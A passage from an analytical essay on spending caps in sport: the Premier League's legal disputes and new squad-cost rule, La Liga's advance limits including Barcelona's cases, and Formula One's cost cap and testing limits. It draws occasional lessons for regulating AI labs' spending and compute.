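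Manchester City brought 20 challenges to the rules and to the league's handling of its deals with First Abu Dhabi Bank, Etihad and the Emirates Palace hotel. City argued, among other things, that the league had a conflict of interest, because it sells sponsorship too and benefits if clubs' sponsorships become less attractive (Michelmores' *Fair football finances and the Independent Football Regulator*). An arbitration tribunal heard the case in June 2024, and the parties published its award that October. In their declarations, Teare, Vajda and Dyson, in *Partial Final Award*, found three faults:

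- The rules of 2021 and 2024 both exempted loans from a club's shareholders.
- The 2024 changes to the pricing test were unlawful.
- Under both versions, a club could not comment on the comparable deals that the league had used until after the league had decided.

The tribunal treated the exemption for loans and the 2024 pricing changes as restrictions by object. It also set aside the league's decisions on the Etihad and First Abu Dhabi Bank deals because City had not seen the evidence in time. It found that the league had unreasonably delayed the bank deal by about three months and the hotel deal by about two.

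Shareholder loans mattered because an owner can subsidise a club with cheap credit as easily as with an overpriced sponsorship. If an owner lends £200 million without interest, and a bank would have charged 6%, the club saves £12 million a year. Over the three seasons assessed under the old loss rules, it saves £36 million, about a third of the £105 million limit. Geoghegan reported that Arsenal, which backed the league in the case, had more than £200 million of shareholder loans. The tribunal put such loans at £1.5 billion of the clubs' £4 billion of borrowing.

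The Premier League could not explain why a test meant to catch owners' subsidies should exempt their loans, which were such a large subsidy. The tribunal saw no difference in principle between this exemption and applying the rules only to sponsors from the Gulf, which would plainly have been discriminatory. The league pointed out that City and 18 other clubs had voted for the exemption, but City still won.

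City lost most of the larger arguments. It had called the league's power to reduce a price price-fixing, but the tribunal compared that power to the EU's limits on state aid, which stop governments from subsidising favoured companies. If an owner pays too much, competition did not set the price, so correcting it restores competition. The tribunal accepted that the loss limits served a legitimate purpose and could hardly work without this power. It also found no bias against Gulf owners.

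The league did lose one argument, that it could not be dominant because the clubs control it. The tribunal found that it was dominant, since 14 of the 20 clubs can impose a rule on the other six. Every financial rule in the league therefore has to satisfy the law on abuse of dominance as well as the law on agreements.

On 22 November 2024 the clubs voted 16 to four to amend the rules, Channels TV reports. City, Newcastle, Nottingham Forest and Aston Villa voted against, according to Sports Mole's *Man City vs. Premier League*. On 13 February 2025 the tribunal ruled that the parts it had found unlawful in its first award were integral to the rules in force from December 2021 to November 2024, so all of those rules were void, Football Legal explains. The tribunal had approved the system's purpose, but three faults in it left the league with no valid rules for almost three years. The amended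 rules stayed in force.

City had already challenged those too, in a second arbitration that it began on 20 January 2025. Its objections were understood to include the treatment of shareholder loans, according to *Manchester City and the Premier League agree settlement over APT rules* (Gardner, 2025). The two sides settled on 8 September 2025. City accepted that the current rules were "valid and binding", and both agreed not to comment further. The settlement left the rules in place without an award on them, and it binds only City and the league, so another club could still raise the same points.

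### The players' union and fixed caps

In August 2020, during the pandemic, clubs in England's third and fourth divisions voted to cap total player pay at £2.5 million a year in League One and £1.5 million in League Two. The caps covered bonuses, taxes and image rights as well as wages, according to Inside World Football's *Panel finds in favour of PFA*. The players' union, the Professional Footballers' Association (PFA), immediately went to arbitration. In February 2021 a panel upheld its claim, and the English Football League withdrew both caps.

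The panel found that the league had breached the constitution of the committee in which English football's leagues and the union negotiate, Sky Sports (2021) reported. It did not rule on the level of the caps or on competition law. The union's chief executive, Gordon Taylor, said the league had pushed the caps through without proper consultation, according to Last Word On Sports. After winning, the union offered to work on "reasonable and proportionate" cost controls, The 42 reported.

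Fixed caps are not unlawful in themselves. English rugby's top league has had one for years, set at £6.4 million for 2025/26, according to McHenry, Antipatis and Dods (2026), in *Sports Law 2026*. The cap includes credits for home-grown and injured players, and each club can exclude one star player from the total. Singer and Peel (2025), in *Sports Law 2025*, conclude that a British sports body may limit salaries as long as the limits are proportionate. Whether the football caps were proportionate was never decided.

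The union's next threat was over a proposed cap. Some Premier League clubs wanted a rule called "anchoring", which would have limited every club's squad costs to five times the broadcast and prize money of the club that finished last. The union threatened legal action with the support of several large agencies, according to GB News' *Premier League clubs vote against controversial salary rules*.

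If the last club received £110 million, the ceiling would be £550 million. Because a separate rule would limit clubs to spending 85% of their income, the ceiling would affect only clubs that earn more than about £647 million, a handful at most. It would have limited every other club's richest rivals, so the contest model suggests that most clubs should have wanted it. Players had a clear reason to object because those few clubs pay the highest wages and drive up bids for the best players.

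### The vote of November 2025

In the week of the second City award, the Premier League postponed its plan to replace its loss limits, according to The Irish Times' *Premier League sponsorship rules declared void in win for Manchester City* (2025). The clubs voted on 21 November 2025, after two years of consultation and trials.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
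| Squad costs limited to 85% of income | 14 | 6 | 0 | Adopted |
| Tests of cash, liquidity and debt | 20 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| Anchoring | 7 | 12 | 1 | Rejected |

AFP's *Premier League clubs overhaul financial rules* (2025) and Sportcal report that the squad-cost rule got exactly the 14 votes it needed, while anchoring got seven. Some clubs that earn far less than the likely ceiling must therefore have voted against anchoring or abstained. Insider Sport's *Premier League rips up PSR playbook as clubs back new financial framework* (2025) notes that the union and several leading clubs had criticised it. A poorer club might also have feared another expensive lawsuit, or hoped to become rich itself.

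### How the new rule works

The squad-cost rule took effect in the 2026/27 season. It limits players' and head coaches' pay, agents' fees and amortisation to 85% of the sum of a club's football revenue and its net profit on player sales. Clubs in European competitions must also meet UEFA's limit of 70%. The Premier League says its higher limit leaves room for clubs outside Europe to challenge those with European income.

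Before each season, the league and each club agree on an estimate of the club's revenue. On 1 March, after the winter transfer window, the league compares the club's squad costs with that estimate, so a sudden fall in income cannot by itself put a club in breach on that date. This avoids the problem that hurt Marseille, though a club may still owe a fine if its final figures show squad costs above 85% of revenue.

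A club that exceeds 85% pays a fine, called a levy. Each club starts with an allowance of 30 percentage points above 85%, so the "red threshold", above which it can be deducted league points, starts at 115%. Every percentage point by which a club exceeds 85% reduces its allowance for the next season by one, and each compliant season restores ten.

A club with an income of £200 million that spends £190 million, or 95%, on its squad every season is £20 million over the 85% threshold. The levy is 1% of the excess for each percentage point above 85%, so the club pays 10% of £20 million, or £2 million.

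| Season | Red threshold | Squad costs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £230m | £190m | £2m levy |
| 2 | £210m | £190m | £2m levy |
| 3 | £190m | £190m | £2m levy |
| 4 | £170m | £190m | 9 points |

For three seasons, the club pays £6 million for £60 million of extra spending. Levies apply only from 2027/28, and a club that stayed under 85% for the previous two seasons can reduce its levy. The levy is lower than UEFA's fines. A club 15 percentage points over its limit pays 15% of the excess in England, and between 25% and 50% to UEFA for a first breach. Because the allowance runs out, a rich owner can't keep overspending by paying the levy every year.

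In the fourth season the club loses six points for being over the threshold and one more for each £6.5 million of the £20 million. On the lowest estimate Burnley's experts gave of how many points money buys, an overspending club now has to go about £138 million past the threshold before it gains more points than it loses, up from about £55 million under the earlier panels' formula. On their highest estimate, it has to go about £28 million past, up from £13 million. The new formula therefore deters large breaches much better, but only above the red threshold, and a club can go well past 85% before reaching it.

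The new rule also closes Chelsea's loophole by changing what the league measures. Selling a hotel or a women's team to a sister company brings in neither football revenue nor profit on players, so it should not raise the limit. But sponsorship counts, so each extra £1 million from an owner's company lets the club spend £850,000 more on its squad. This makes the rules on associated parties that City accepted in 2025 even more important.

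Separate tests cover solvency. Each club must show that it has at least £12.5 million available every month, could absorb an £85 million shock, and has liabilities, including shareholder loans, of at most 90% of its adjusted assets, a limit that falls to 80% by 2028/29. This separation should help the league in court, because it can defend a limit on wages as a rule about fair competition and no longer has to defend it as the only way to prevent bankruptcy. A club that disputes a decision has seven days to challenge it and can then go to arbitration, with a fast track if points are at stake.

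### Why some rules stood and others fell

The tribunals seldom objected to a limit's purpose. The associated-party rules were unlawful because they treated two kinds of owner subsidy differently, kept affected clubs from seeing evidence, and, after 2024, left too little room for honest disagreement about a price. Before then, the word "evidently" in the rules had let some inflated deals through, but it also protected fair ones, which the tribunal thought necessary. A regulator therefore has to tolerate some cheating to keep its rule lawful.

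Rules were also more vulnerable to legal challenge when they limited the income of people who had no part in making them. Agents overturned a cap on their fees in England, and players overturned caps on their pay. Even members' consent gives limited protection, since Manchester City successfully challenged an exemption it had voted for. An AI lab that signed an agreement to slow down could also challenge it later, and so could customers or employees who never signed.

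In *ROGON*, the European Court of Justice held that judges may assess separately each group of provisions with its own aim or effect, unless splitting them would be artificial. If a league writes its cap, price test and procedures so that each can work alone, it therefore has a better chance of keeping the rest when one fails in court.

A rule also falls outside the competition rules in Article 101 if a government has expressly given an association power to make it, requires the association to act in the public interest, and keeps effective control. Football has not used this route. In *ROGON*, the German government said it had given the football association no such authority, so the agents' challenge could go ahead and the association has to justify its rules to the German courts.

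## Spain's La Liga: a limit set before the money is spent

La Liga, the association of the 42 clubs in Spain's top two divisions, sets each club's spending limit before the season and can refuse to register a player who would take the club over it. An unregistered player cannot play in the league, so a club gains nothing on the pitch by signing someone it cannot afford. English and European panels, by contrast, judge a club's spending long after its players have played.

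La Liga has limited its clubs' spending in advance since 2013. In LaLiga's *Informe Económico Financiero 2024/25* (2026), its president, Javier Tebas, calls the system a collective pact, not an outside imposition. However, a 1990 Spanish law had already made professional leagues responsible for supervising their members' finances, and a 2022 law kept that duty. La Liga's rules are therefore closer than most leagues' to the state-backed kind that falls outside Article 101, though a court would still ask how much control the government keeps.

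### From a budget to a limit

LaLiga's *Standards for the Preparation of the Budgets of Clubs and SADs* (2023) sets out how the league approves club budgets (SADs are clubs organised as companies). Each club sends the league a budget for the coming season by 30 April. The league's Validation Body normally accepts or rejects it by 10 June, before the summer's main signings.

The limit covers wages, social security, bonuses, agents' commissions and amortisation for the first team, its coaches, the reserves and the youth teams. The league calculates the limit by taking the club's expected income and subtracting all costs unrelated to the squad, as well as past losses that have not yet counted against a limit. For example, an invented Spanish club, Costaverde, might submit this budget.

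| Costaverde, € million | Club's budget | Budget after the league's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 30 | 30 |
| Broadcasting | 70 | 65 |
| Sponsorship and merchandise | 43 | 40 |
| Profit on player sales | 7 | 7 |
| **Total income** | **150** | **142** |
| Costs other than the squad | −50 | −50 |
| Last season's loss | −12 | −12 |
| **Squad-cost limit** | **88** | **80** |

Costaverde forecast its broadcasting income as if it would finish sixth, although it usually finishes around twelfth, so the Validation Body used a more realistic figure. It also cut a sponsorship to fair market value, which La Liga can do to any contract, whether or not the sponsor is an associated party. The league can ask an independent expert for a valuation, and the club pays the expert if its own figure differs from the expert's by more than 15%.

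Debt lowers a club's limit because interest counts among the costs. A large loan repayment can lower it further, since the club must also show that it will have cash in hand at the start and end of every month. New capital from shareholders can raise the limit, within set bounds.

The limit can also change during the season. If Costaverde sells a player at a profit, it can apply for an increase. If its audited loss turns out to be €15 million instead of €12 million, the limit falls by €3 million on 1 December.

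### What a club over its limit can do

To register a player, a club enters the fee, contract terms, agents and taxes into the league's software, and league staff check them, according to Firstpost. The club has to show that it has room under its spending limit, whereas in England the league has to find a breach and prosecute it.

La Liga does not cancel existing contracts, though, so a club whose income falls can stay above its limit for years. During that time it may spend only part of its savings, usually 50% to 60%, on new players, according to TigerScores' *How the La Liga Salary Cap System Controls Roster Building*.

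Suppose Costaverde's squad costs €95 million against its limit of €80 million. If it lets a player go and saves €10 million a year, the 50% rate allows it to register a replacement who costs €5 million a year. To get down to €80 million this way, it has to let go of players who cost €30 million and replace them with players who cost €15 million. This works like a 100% tax on signings, because every euro spent on a new player requires two euros of savings. Once the club is back within its limit, it can spend everything it saves, which Spanish football calls the 1:1 rule.

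A club can temporarily exceed the limit to replace a player with a long-term injury. McHenry and colleagues describe another exception, a "wild card" that lets a club renew one player's contract on slightly easier terms.

### Barcelona

Nahon's *Barcelone : le chiffre colossal de la masse salariale cette saison* reports that Barcelona's squad cost €636 million in 2019/20, or 74% of the club's income. The next season, with stadiums closed, the share reached 98%. Barcelona's La Liga spending limit fell from above €600 million before the pandemic to below €100 million by September 2021.

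Lionel Messi's contract with Barcelona ran out on 30 June 2021. He and the club agreed on a new one at much lower pay, but Barcelona was too far over its spending limit to get the new registration it required. In August the club announced that he was leaving, and he joined Paris Saint-Germain. La Liga had enforced its limit, even when it affected the league's most famous player, without bringing charges or holding a hearing.

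| Date | Barcelona's limit, € million |
|---|---|
| 2019/20 | more than 600 |
| September 2021 | less than 100 |
| March 2022 | below zero |
| September 2022 | more than 600 |
| Early 2024 | 204 |
| September 2024 | 426 |
| February 2025 | 463 |
| September 2025 | 351 |
| March 2026 | 433 |
| September 2026 | 583 |

Barcelona's limit fell below zero in March 2022 because the club's losses and other costs exceeded its income. That summer the club sold a quarter of its La Liga television income for the next 25 years to an American investment firm, and almost half of its media company to other investors. The league counted the proceeds toward the limit, which rose by more than €600 million in six months. Barcelona registered new players, including the striker Robert Lewandowski, and won the league.

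A sale like this raises a club's limit now and lowers it in later seasons. Suppose Costaverde sells a tenth of its broadcasting income for 25 years, worth €6.5 million a year, and receives €80 million. Its limit doubles to €160 million for one season, then is €6.5 million lower than it would have been in each of the other 24. According to LaLiga, its clubs recorded almost €1.4 billion from sales of future income and subsidiaries across 2021/22 and 2022/23, mostly by Barcelona and Real Madrid.

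By June 2023 La Liga's rules spread the income from such sales over the seasons each sale covered. A club can still count some of it early, up to a ceiling based on 5% of its average turnover. That ceiling covers all such sales the club has ever made, taken together. If a club buys the asset back, its spending limit falls by the price.

The buyers of the media company were slow to pay, and in 2024 Barcelona's auditors made the club write down the company's value. By then the club's limit had dropped to €204 million. It recovered to €426 million after the summer of 2024, AP reported.

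### Dani Olmo's registration

Barcelona signed the midfielder Dani Olmo in August 2024 without room for him under its spending limit. It registered him until 31 December under an exception for another player's long-term injury. To keep him registered after that, it needed more income, so it sold long-term rights to VIP boxes in its rebuilt stadium for €100 million.

The league held that Barcelona had not proved the sale in time, and the registration lapsed. La Liga and the Spanish football federation then refused to register Olmo again, because a club could not register the same player twice in one season. Barcelona appealed to the National Sports Council, the government body for sport, which suspended the refusal in January 2025, and Olmo kept playing. In April the council ruled for the club because the committee that refused him had no power to do so. As in the Paris Saint-Germain case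 at CAS, the club won on procedure, and the ruling did not settle whether the income should count.

La Liga had first accepted the VIP boxes as income, but it changed its mind that spring, when the club's audited figures did not include the sale. According to Briefly's *Barca salary cap drops 112m, doubled by Madrid*, La Liga cut Barcelona's limit from €463 million to €351 million in September 2025 and said one reason was that the auditors would not yet count the €100 million. By then Barcelona had won the 2024/25 title with Olmo in the team.

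In March 2026 Barcelona's squad still cost at least 15% more than its limit, by the figures in RealGM's *Barcelonas Spending Cap Rises Nearly $116M Boosting Summer Transfers*. Barcelona won the league that season, its second title in the three years it spent outside the 1:1 rule. By September it was back on the rule, according to Europa Press' *El Real Madrid sigue siendo el club de LaLiga con mayor Límite* (2026).

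The restriction still caused Barcelona problems. In the summer of 2025, the goalkeeper Joan García and the forward Marcus Rashford had to wait to be registered while the club looked for room under its limit, as Sports Illustrated's *Barcelona Suffer Huge Salary Cap Drop* describes. But a club with a strong squad and academy can cope with a rule that mainly limits new signings.

### Losses and debts

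La Liga's own figures for all 42 clubs show how spending and losses have developed.

| Season | Squad costs, €m | Squad costs as share of income | Net result, €m | Net result without one-off sales, €m | Gross debt, €m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 2,724 | 63% | 225 | 225 | 2,589 |
| 2019/20 | 2,999 | 70% | 52 | 52 | 3,436 |
| 2020/21 | 2,937 | 89% | −899 | −899 | 3,353 |
| 2021/22 | 2,972 | 79% | −140 | −723 | 4,336 |
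| 2022/23 | 3,026 | 73% | 244 | −564 | 5,681 |
| 2023/24 | 2,911 | 66% | −331 | −407 | 5,713 |
| 2024/25 | 2,936 | 60% | −81 | −176 | 6,771 |

La Liga's squad costs have hardly changed since 2019/20, while ordinary income has grown by more than a fifth. No other cap in football has such a clear record of holding spending down. Part of the restraint is due to the pandemic and flat broadcasting income, which would have made clubs careful under any rules.

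The limits did not prevent the huge loss of 2020/21, because the league had set them before anyone knew how long stadiums would stay closed. La Liga then spread the deduction for pandemic losses over five seasons, whereas a strict rule would have taken it all at once. A club that lost €100 million to the pandemic has its limit cut by €15 million in the first season, €20 million in each of the next two and €22.5 million in each of the last two.

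Without one-off sales, the clubs would have lost €564 million in 2022/23 instead of making a profit. Losses have shrunk every season since, whether or not such sales are counted, except in 2023/24, when the sales dried up.

Gross debt has more than doubled, but the league's report attributes most of the increase to stadiums and other building. Stadium loans and a league investment scheme called LaLiga Impulso make up 53% of it. Other financial debt, net of cash and similar assets, rose from €1.05 billion in 2018/19 to €1.19 billion in 2024/25. That is reassuring if the new stadiums earn what the clubs expect.

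LaLiga Impulso also weakens the league's case against Barcelona's methods, because the league restricted its clubs' sales of future income while making an exception for its own. An outside investor funds 50-year loans to the clubs and is paid from broadcasting income. Clubs must put at least 70% of the money into infrastructure, but they could use up to 15% to spend on players beyond their normal limits.

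### The price of being stricter

Spanish clubs compete with English ones for players and in European competitions. The Premier League's limit of 85% of income would let Costaverde spend €121 million on its squad instead of €80 million. In the contest model, a club that spends €121 million wins three times in five against one that spends €80 million. But Costaverde would also lose €29 million a year, which somebody would have to cover. Barcelona and Real Madrid have no rich owner to cover such a loss.

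If La Liga's clubs had spent 85% of their income on their squads in 2024/25, they would have spent about €1.2 billion more than they did. Even at UEFA's limit of 70%, they would have spent about €490 million more. La Liga's rule does not explain all of this difference, because some clubs choose to spend less than their limit. Clubs spent €925 million on buying players that season, down from €1.5 billion in 2019/20.

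Tebas blames the Premier League, which has looser rules. He told Europa Press that it and the Championship together lose €2 billion, and his colleague Javier Gómez said English inflation spreads to other leagues. They have a point, since owners who cover losses in one country make players more expensive in every country. Tebas also said that the clubs had no objections to the controls, though Soccer Interaction reports that some clubs have disagreed with the controls in recent years.

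The rules handicap some clubs more than others. Real Madrid won the Champions League under them in 2022 and 2024. Its limit for 2026/27 is €833 million, because clubs with healthy finances can use their savings to raise their limits by up to 25%. Sevilla's limit is about €20 million. Real Madrid and Barcelona together have about 45% of the top division's total limit, and Tebas himself worries about a gap between the richest clubs and the rest. Stricter limits tied to income leave poorer clubs less room to catch up.

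A country that capped its AI labs' spending while others did not would face the same problem. Its researchers and investors could move abroad as easily as Messi moved to Paris.

### Does control in advance replace punishment?

La Liga's advance limit largely works for ordinary overspending. Everton's excess led to a 17-month process and an appeal, while a Spanish club with the same plans would have found out during the transfer window that it could not register the players. La Liga can enforce its limit this way because it controls who can play in its matches. A body that had to approve AI training runs in advance would need similar control over something the labs cannot do without, such as chips.

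The dispute then shifts to what counts as income. Barcelona used the sale of the VIP boxes to support Olmo's registration, and the league removed that income from its calculation only after he had been playing for months. Barcelona had already gained much of the benefit, but the correction still came within months and reduced what the club could spend next.

Even with advance checks, a league still has to investigate whether clubs are lying. The contract a club submits to La Liga's staff would not reveal a disguised payer of the kind the commission found at Manchester City. The Validation Body can change a club's limit if it concludes that the real deal differs from the one on paper, but someone has to discover the difference first.

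The penalty for serious false reporting is also light. A club that misstates an amount worth at least 10% of its turnover has its next limit cut by 15%. Costaverde would lose €12 million of spending room for one season after hiding at least €13.5 million. If the club is already over its limit, the cut applies only once it has room under the limit again.

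## Formula One: a cap on development, with limits on testing and computing

Formula One teams design and build their own cars, so they spend much of their money on engineers, prototypes and testing. Their cap is the closest thing in sport to a limit on research and development. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), introduced it in 2021 and set the same sum for every team. Extra income does not raise the limit, whereas in football it mostly does, so a team that wants to cheat has to hide costs instead of inflating income.

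The cap mainly affected the richest teams. Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull had to cut spending to meet it, according to PlanetF1's *Fresh F1 cost cap ruling triggers scramble for teams to avoid breach*. Anderson wrote in *How F1 uses windtunnels, and how it'll change* that the first cap, $145 million, was still a "dream budget" for at least half the grid. Suppose one team spends $400 million a year and another $120 million. In the contest model, the richer team wins 77% of the time. Capping its spending at $145 million reduces that to 55%, even if the poorer team spends no more than before.

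### What counts toward the cap

The cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, before additions for inflation and extra races. With those additions, the 2025 limit was about £131 million, or roughly $165 million, calculated from an overspend of £627,000 that equalled 0.48% of the cap. The cap for 2026 is $215 million, about $50 million above that limit. Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* gives the increase as $80 million, which is the rise from the $135 million base. Part of the increase covers costs that used to be outside the cap, such as some capital spending, according to Motor Sport's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*

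The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) cover the cost of developing, building, testing and racing the cars, but exclude 27 kinds of cost. These include pay for drivers and the three other highest-paid people, marketing, property, and flights and hotels for races. Engines are also outside the cap, up to a maximum price, because engine makers have had their own cap since 2023. Federico Lodi, who directs the FIA's financial rules, told RacingNews365 that he would have preferred five or six exclusions, but that the FIA had to make concessions.

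An invented team, Calder, might report these figures for 2026.

| Calder in 2026, $ million | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 400 |
| Two drivers | −45 |
| Three highest-paid other staff | −15 |
| Engines | −20 |
| Marketing | −35 |
| Flights and hotels | −15 |
| Property, finance, legal and personnel departments | −30 |
| Staff bonuses | −12 |
| Employer's social security | −18 |
| Parts from a sister company, raised to fair value | +7 |
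| **Costs under the cap** | **217** |

Calder is $2 million, or 0.9%, over the cap, and would have complied without the last adjustment. That adjustment covers parts worth $9 million that a sister company sold it for $2 million. The FIA counts the higher of the price and the fair value. Football's regulators check whether an owner has paid its club too much, while the FIA checks whether a team has paid its owner's other companies too little. The FIA's test also covers an outside supplier that gives a team a special price because the supplier does business with the team's owner.

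Teams have to count research and development in the year they pay for it, so they cannot spread the cost over later seasons as Chelsea did with transfer fees. If a team wrote off a machine early, before 2026, and later returns it to use, the 2026 rules add the write-off back, so the team cannot use the machine at no cost under the new cap.

Under an equal cap, a team in a country with high wages can buy less. The FIA therefore lets a team there divide its local pay, up to $250,000 per employee, by a factor based on average wages. If the factor is 1.4, a wage bill of $70 million counts as $50 million.

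### Annual accounts and factory visits

Each team must file its figures by 31 March, with a report from its auditor. It also files interim figures for January to April by the end of June, so the FIA can warn it while it still has time to cut its spending. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director sign the documents, and so does whoever ultimately controls the team. The FIA can sanction them personally for signing something they should have known was untrue.

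Teams must keep their emails for five years, and the FIA can demand the electronic devices of a team and its staff. Rivals can file complaints. When reviewing the 2022 accounts, FIA staff also visited factories to check what teams were doing outside Formula One.

Withholding accounts is a poor strategy under these rules because a team that fails to file must lose championship points. A team that pays a fine late cannot race until it pays. In football, by contrast, Leicester City lost no extra points for failing to file.

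The 2025 review took eight months, and the FIA reaches a decision on every team before the next season ends. A football commission needed almost eight years to rule on Manchester City. The FIA has only 11 teams to check, and it does not have to estimate what a sponsorship is worth.

### Limits on wind tunnels and computers

Formula One has limited testing for longer than it has limited spending. Air flowing over a car presses it onto the track, which lets it corner faster. Teams therefore test new shapes on models in wind tunnels and in computer simulations. Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* describes how the FIA put both under one formula in 2014, measuring a tunnel's running time in hours and computing in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. The more a team used of one, the less it could use of the other.

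The present rules divide the year into six periods of about eight weeks and set separate limits on wind-tunnel testing and computing. Under the FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026), a wind-tunnel run starts when the air speed passes 5 metres a second, and the team may not alter the model until the air has almost stopped. Models can be no larger than 60% of full size, and the air can move no faster than 50 metres a second. Each team names one tunnel for the year, and any test an outside company runs for the team counts towards its limit.

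The FIA limits both the number of new designs a team can simulate and the computing it can use to do so. It counts computing in allocation unit hours, which are the number of processor cores multiplied by the hours they run and their clock speed in gigahertz. A thousand cores running at 3 gigahertz for ten hours use 30,000 units. The baseline in 2025 was 6 million units a period, enough to keep about 1,500 such cores running day and night for eight weeks. This unit is easy to check, but it does not measure the arithmetic done. A core that does more work in each clock cycle uses no more of the allowance, so teams have a reason to buy processors that do more work per cycle.

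Teams also have a reason to get two results from one test. The FIA requires models to be symmetrical, so a team cannot test one design on the left of the car and another on the right. It also bans teams from using a single simulation to work out the effects of separate parts. A compute cap on AI training would need an equally careful definition of what counts as one run.

A team's limits on testing and computing depend on its championship position. The leader gets 70% of the baseline, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth. The FIA resets these percentages in January and at mid-season. Motorsport Week's *Could the F1 grid be reshaped by the reset of aerodynamic testing* (2025) gives the baseline as 320 runs and 2,000 simulations. The other limits come from an appendix to the FIA's *2025 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2024).

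| Allowance for one period in 2025 | First | Baseline | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline | 70% | 100% | 115% |
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Hours in the tunnel | 280 | 400 | 460 |
| New designs simulated | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Computing, million unit hours | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Over six periods the last-placed team gets 2,208 wind-tunnel runs and the champion 1,344. Success therefore reduces a team's ability to improve, whereas a football club under a cap tied to income can spend more after it wins. Finishing one place lower gains a team only 16 runs a period at the baseline, which is too few to give it a reason to lose.

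The FIA also controls when development happens. Each team must close its design offices for two weeks in summer and nine days from 24 December, with no tunnel, simulation or design work, even by contractors. The FIA also banned wind-tunnel and simulation work on the 2026 cars until 1 January 2025 (Cooper 2023, *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing*). Haas and Sauber had gained from starting early on the 2022 cars. According to The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work*, the ban stopped teams from sacrificing a season to get a head start. Engineers could still think about the new cars during the ban, but they could not test their ideas in a wind tunnel or simulation.

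### Red Bull's overspend

Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title by eight points, in the last race of the cap's first season. In October 2022 the FIA announced that the team had broken the cap. Red Bull denied the breach and then settled, according to Autosport's *FIA hands Red Bull $7m fine, aero testing reduction*.

Red Bull was £1.864 million, or 1.6%, over the cap. Sports Illustrated's *Red Bull, FIA Agreement Details Released After F1 Cost Cap Breach* (2022) reports that the team had made errors in 13 areas, including catering, sick pay and the value of unused parts. The FIA accepted that if the team had correctly applied for a British research tax credit, it would have been only 0.37% over. The 2026 rules no longer let teams use such credits to reduce their costs under the cap.

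Red Bull agreed to a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its testing for 12 months. The fine was more than three times the overspend, a far higher rate than UEFA's for a first breach of similar size. It did not count against Red Bull's cap, so it did not reduce what the team could spend on the car, but the testing cut did limit the car's development. As champion, Red Bull was due 70% of the baseline in 2023, and the cut lowered this to 63%, or about 202 test runs a period, compared with 240 for second-placed Ferrari.

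Christian Horner, who ran Red Bull, said the lost testing would make the car between a quarter and half a second slower per lap. Rivals thought the penalty too light. Laurent Mekies, then at Ferrari, objected that the FIA had not lowered Red Bull's cap, so the team could spend the money saved on testing in other areas, such as making the car lighter. The objection is a good one, because the rules let the FIA lower a team's future cap, which would have reduced the advantage that overspending buys.

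Red Bull then won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. That makes Horner's estimate look high, though the team was far enough ahead to lose a good deal of speed and still win. Its advantage disappeared during 2024, and the lost testing may have contributed.

Others wanted the FIA to deduct points from 2021, but a settlement can't include that penalty. Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* explains that by settling, Red Bull made sure it would keep its results. The alternative, a hearing before independent judges, would have taken longer and could have changed who won the title a year after the last race. The FIA got an admission and a quick penalty, but gave up the sanction that a team in a close title race would fear most.

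### Later breaches

| Season | Team | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Williams | Filed accounts late | $25,000 |
| 2021 | Aston Martin | Reporting errors, under the cap | $450,000 |
| 2021 | Red Bull | 1.6% over the cap | $7 million and 10% less testing |
| 2024 | Aston Martin | Filed unsigned accounts | None |
| 2025 | Williams | 0.48% over the cap | Undisclosed fine and 1.5% less testing |
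| 2025 | Alpine | Reporting errors, under the cap | Undisclosed fine |

The FIA found every team compliant for 2022 and 2023. Reuters' *Motor racing-Aston Martin escape sanctions after 'very minor' F1 cost cap breach* (2025) mentions earlier speculation about a larger breach for 2024, but the FIA found none.

Williams overspent in 2025 because it left out administrative costs of changing its company structure, according to *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*. The FIA accepted that the team had neither gained nor sought an advantage, but cut its testing by 1.5%, or about five runs a period for a team on the baseline. F1VILÁG's *A Williams és az Alpine is megsértette az F1 pénzügyi szabályait* (2026) notes that the FIA did not publish the size of the fine. That is a mistake if the FIA wants to deter other teams, because they cannot weigh a fine without knowing its size.

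The FIA has not yet found any team more than 2% over the cap. Until 2025 a breach of up to 5% counted as minor, and the 2026 rules lowered that threshold to 2%. Above the threshold, the FIA cannot settle, and the judges must deduct constructors' points. Under the 2026 cap, 2% is $4.3 million, so a team still has some room to overspend without an automatic points deduction. Red Bull's 1.6% overspend would still be a minor breach.

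### Staff in sister companies

The most persistent suspicion concerns teams' work outside Formula One. Several teams have sister companies that design road cars, yachts or bicycles, and the cap does not cover those projects. A team could pay an engineer from the yacht budget and apply what the engineer learned there to the race car. Attention fell on Mercedes, whose technical director James Allison had worked on an America's Cup yacht, and on Red Bull, whose designer Adrian Newey also worked on outside projects. Scott reports in *Mercedes and Red Bull operations revealed as FIA clamp down* that both teams said the FIA was welcome to look.

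Autosport reported that in 2023 the FIA issued a technical directive, TD45, requiring teams to count the cost of intellectual property they use from outside projects toward the cap. A team may sell Formula One technology to a yacht builder, but it may not develop something in the yacht business and use it in Formula One without counting the cost. The Race's *How FIA’s trying to close an F1 team ‘side project’ loophole* compares staff who move between Formula One and outside projects to lawyers who bill different clients for their hours. PlanetF1 reported that some teams, which it did not name, had to find savings after the directive. If so, some teams had been using intellectual property from outside projects without counting its cost.

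The 2026 rules go further, letting a team exclude an employee's pay from the cap only if it can identify the outside work separately, without dividing up a salary. If an engineer on $200,000 spends half the year on the race car and half on a yacht, the full salary therefore appears to count, not $100,000. The exceptions are a few activities close to the sport, such as making engines or supplying parts to another team. If an outside project stops qualifying, the team must add back what it excluded for that project over the previous two years.

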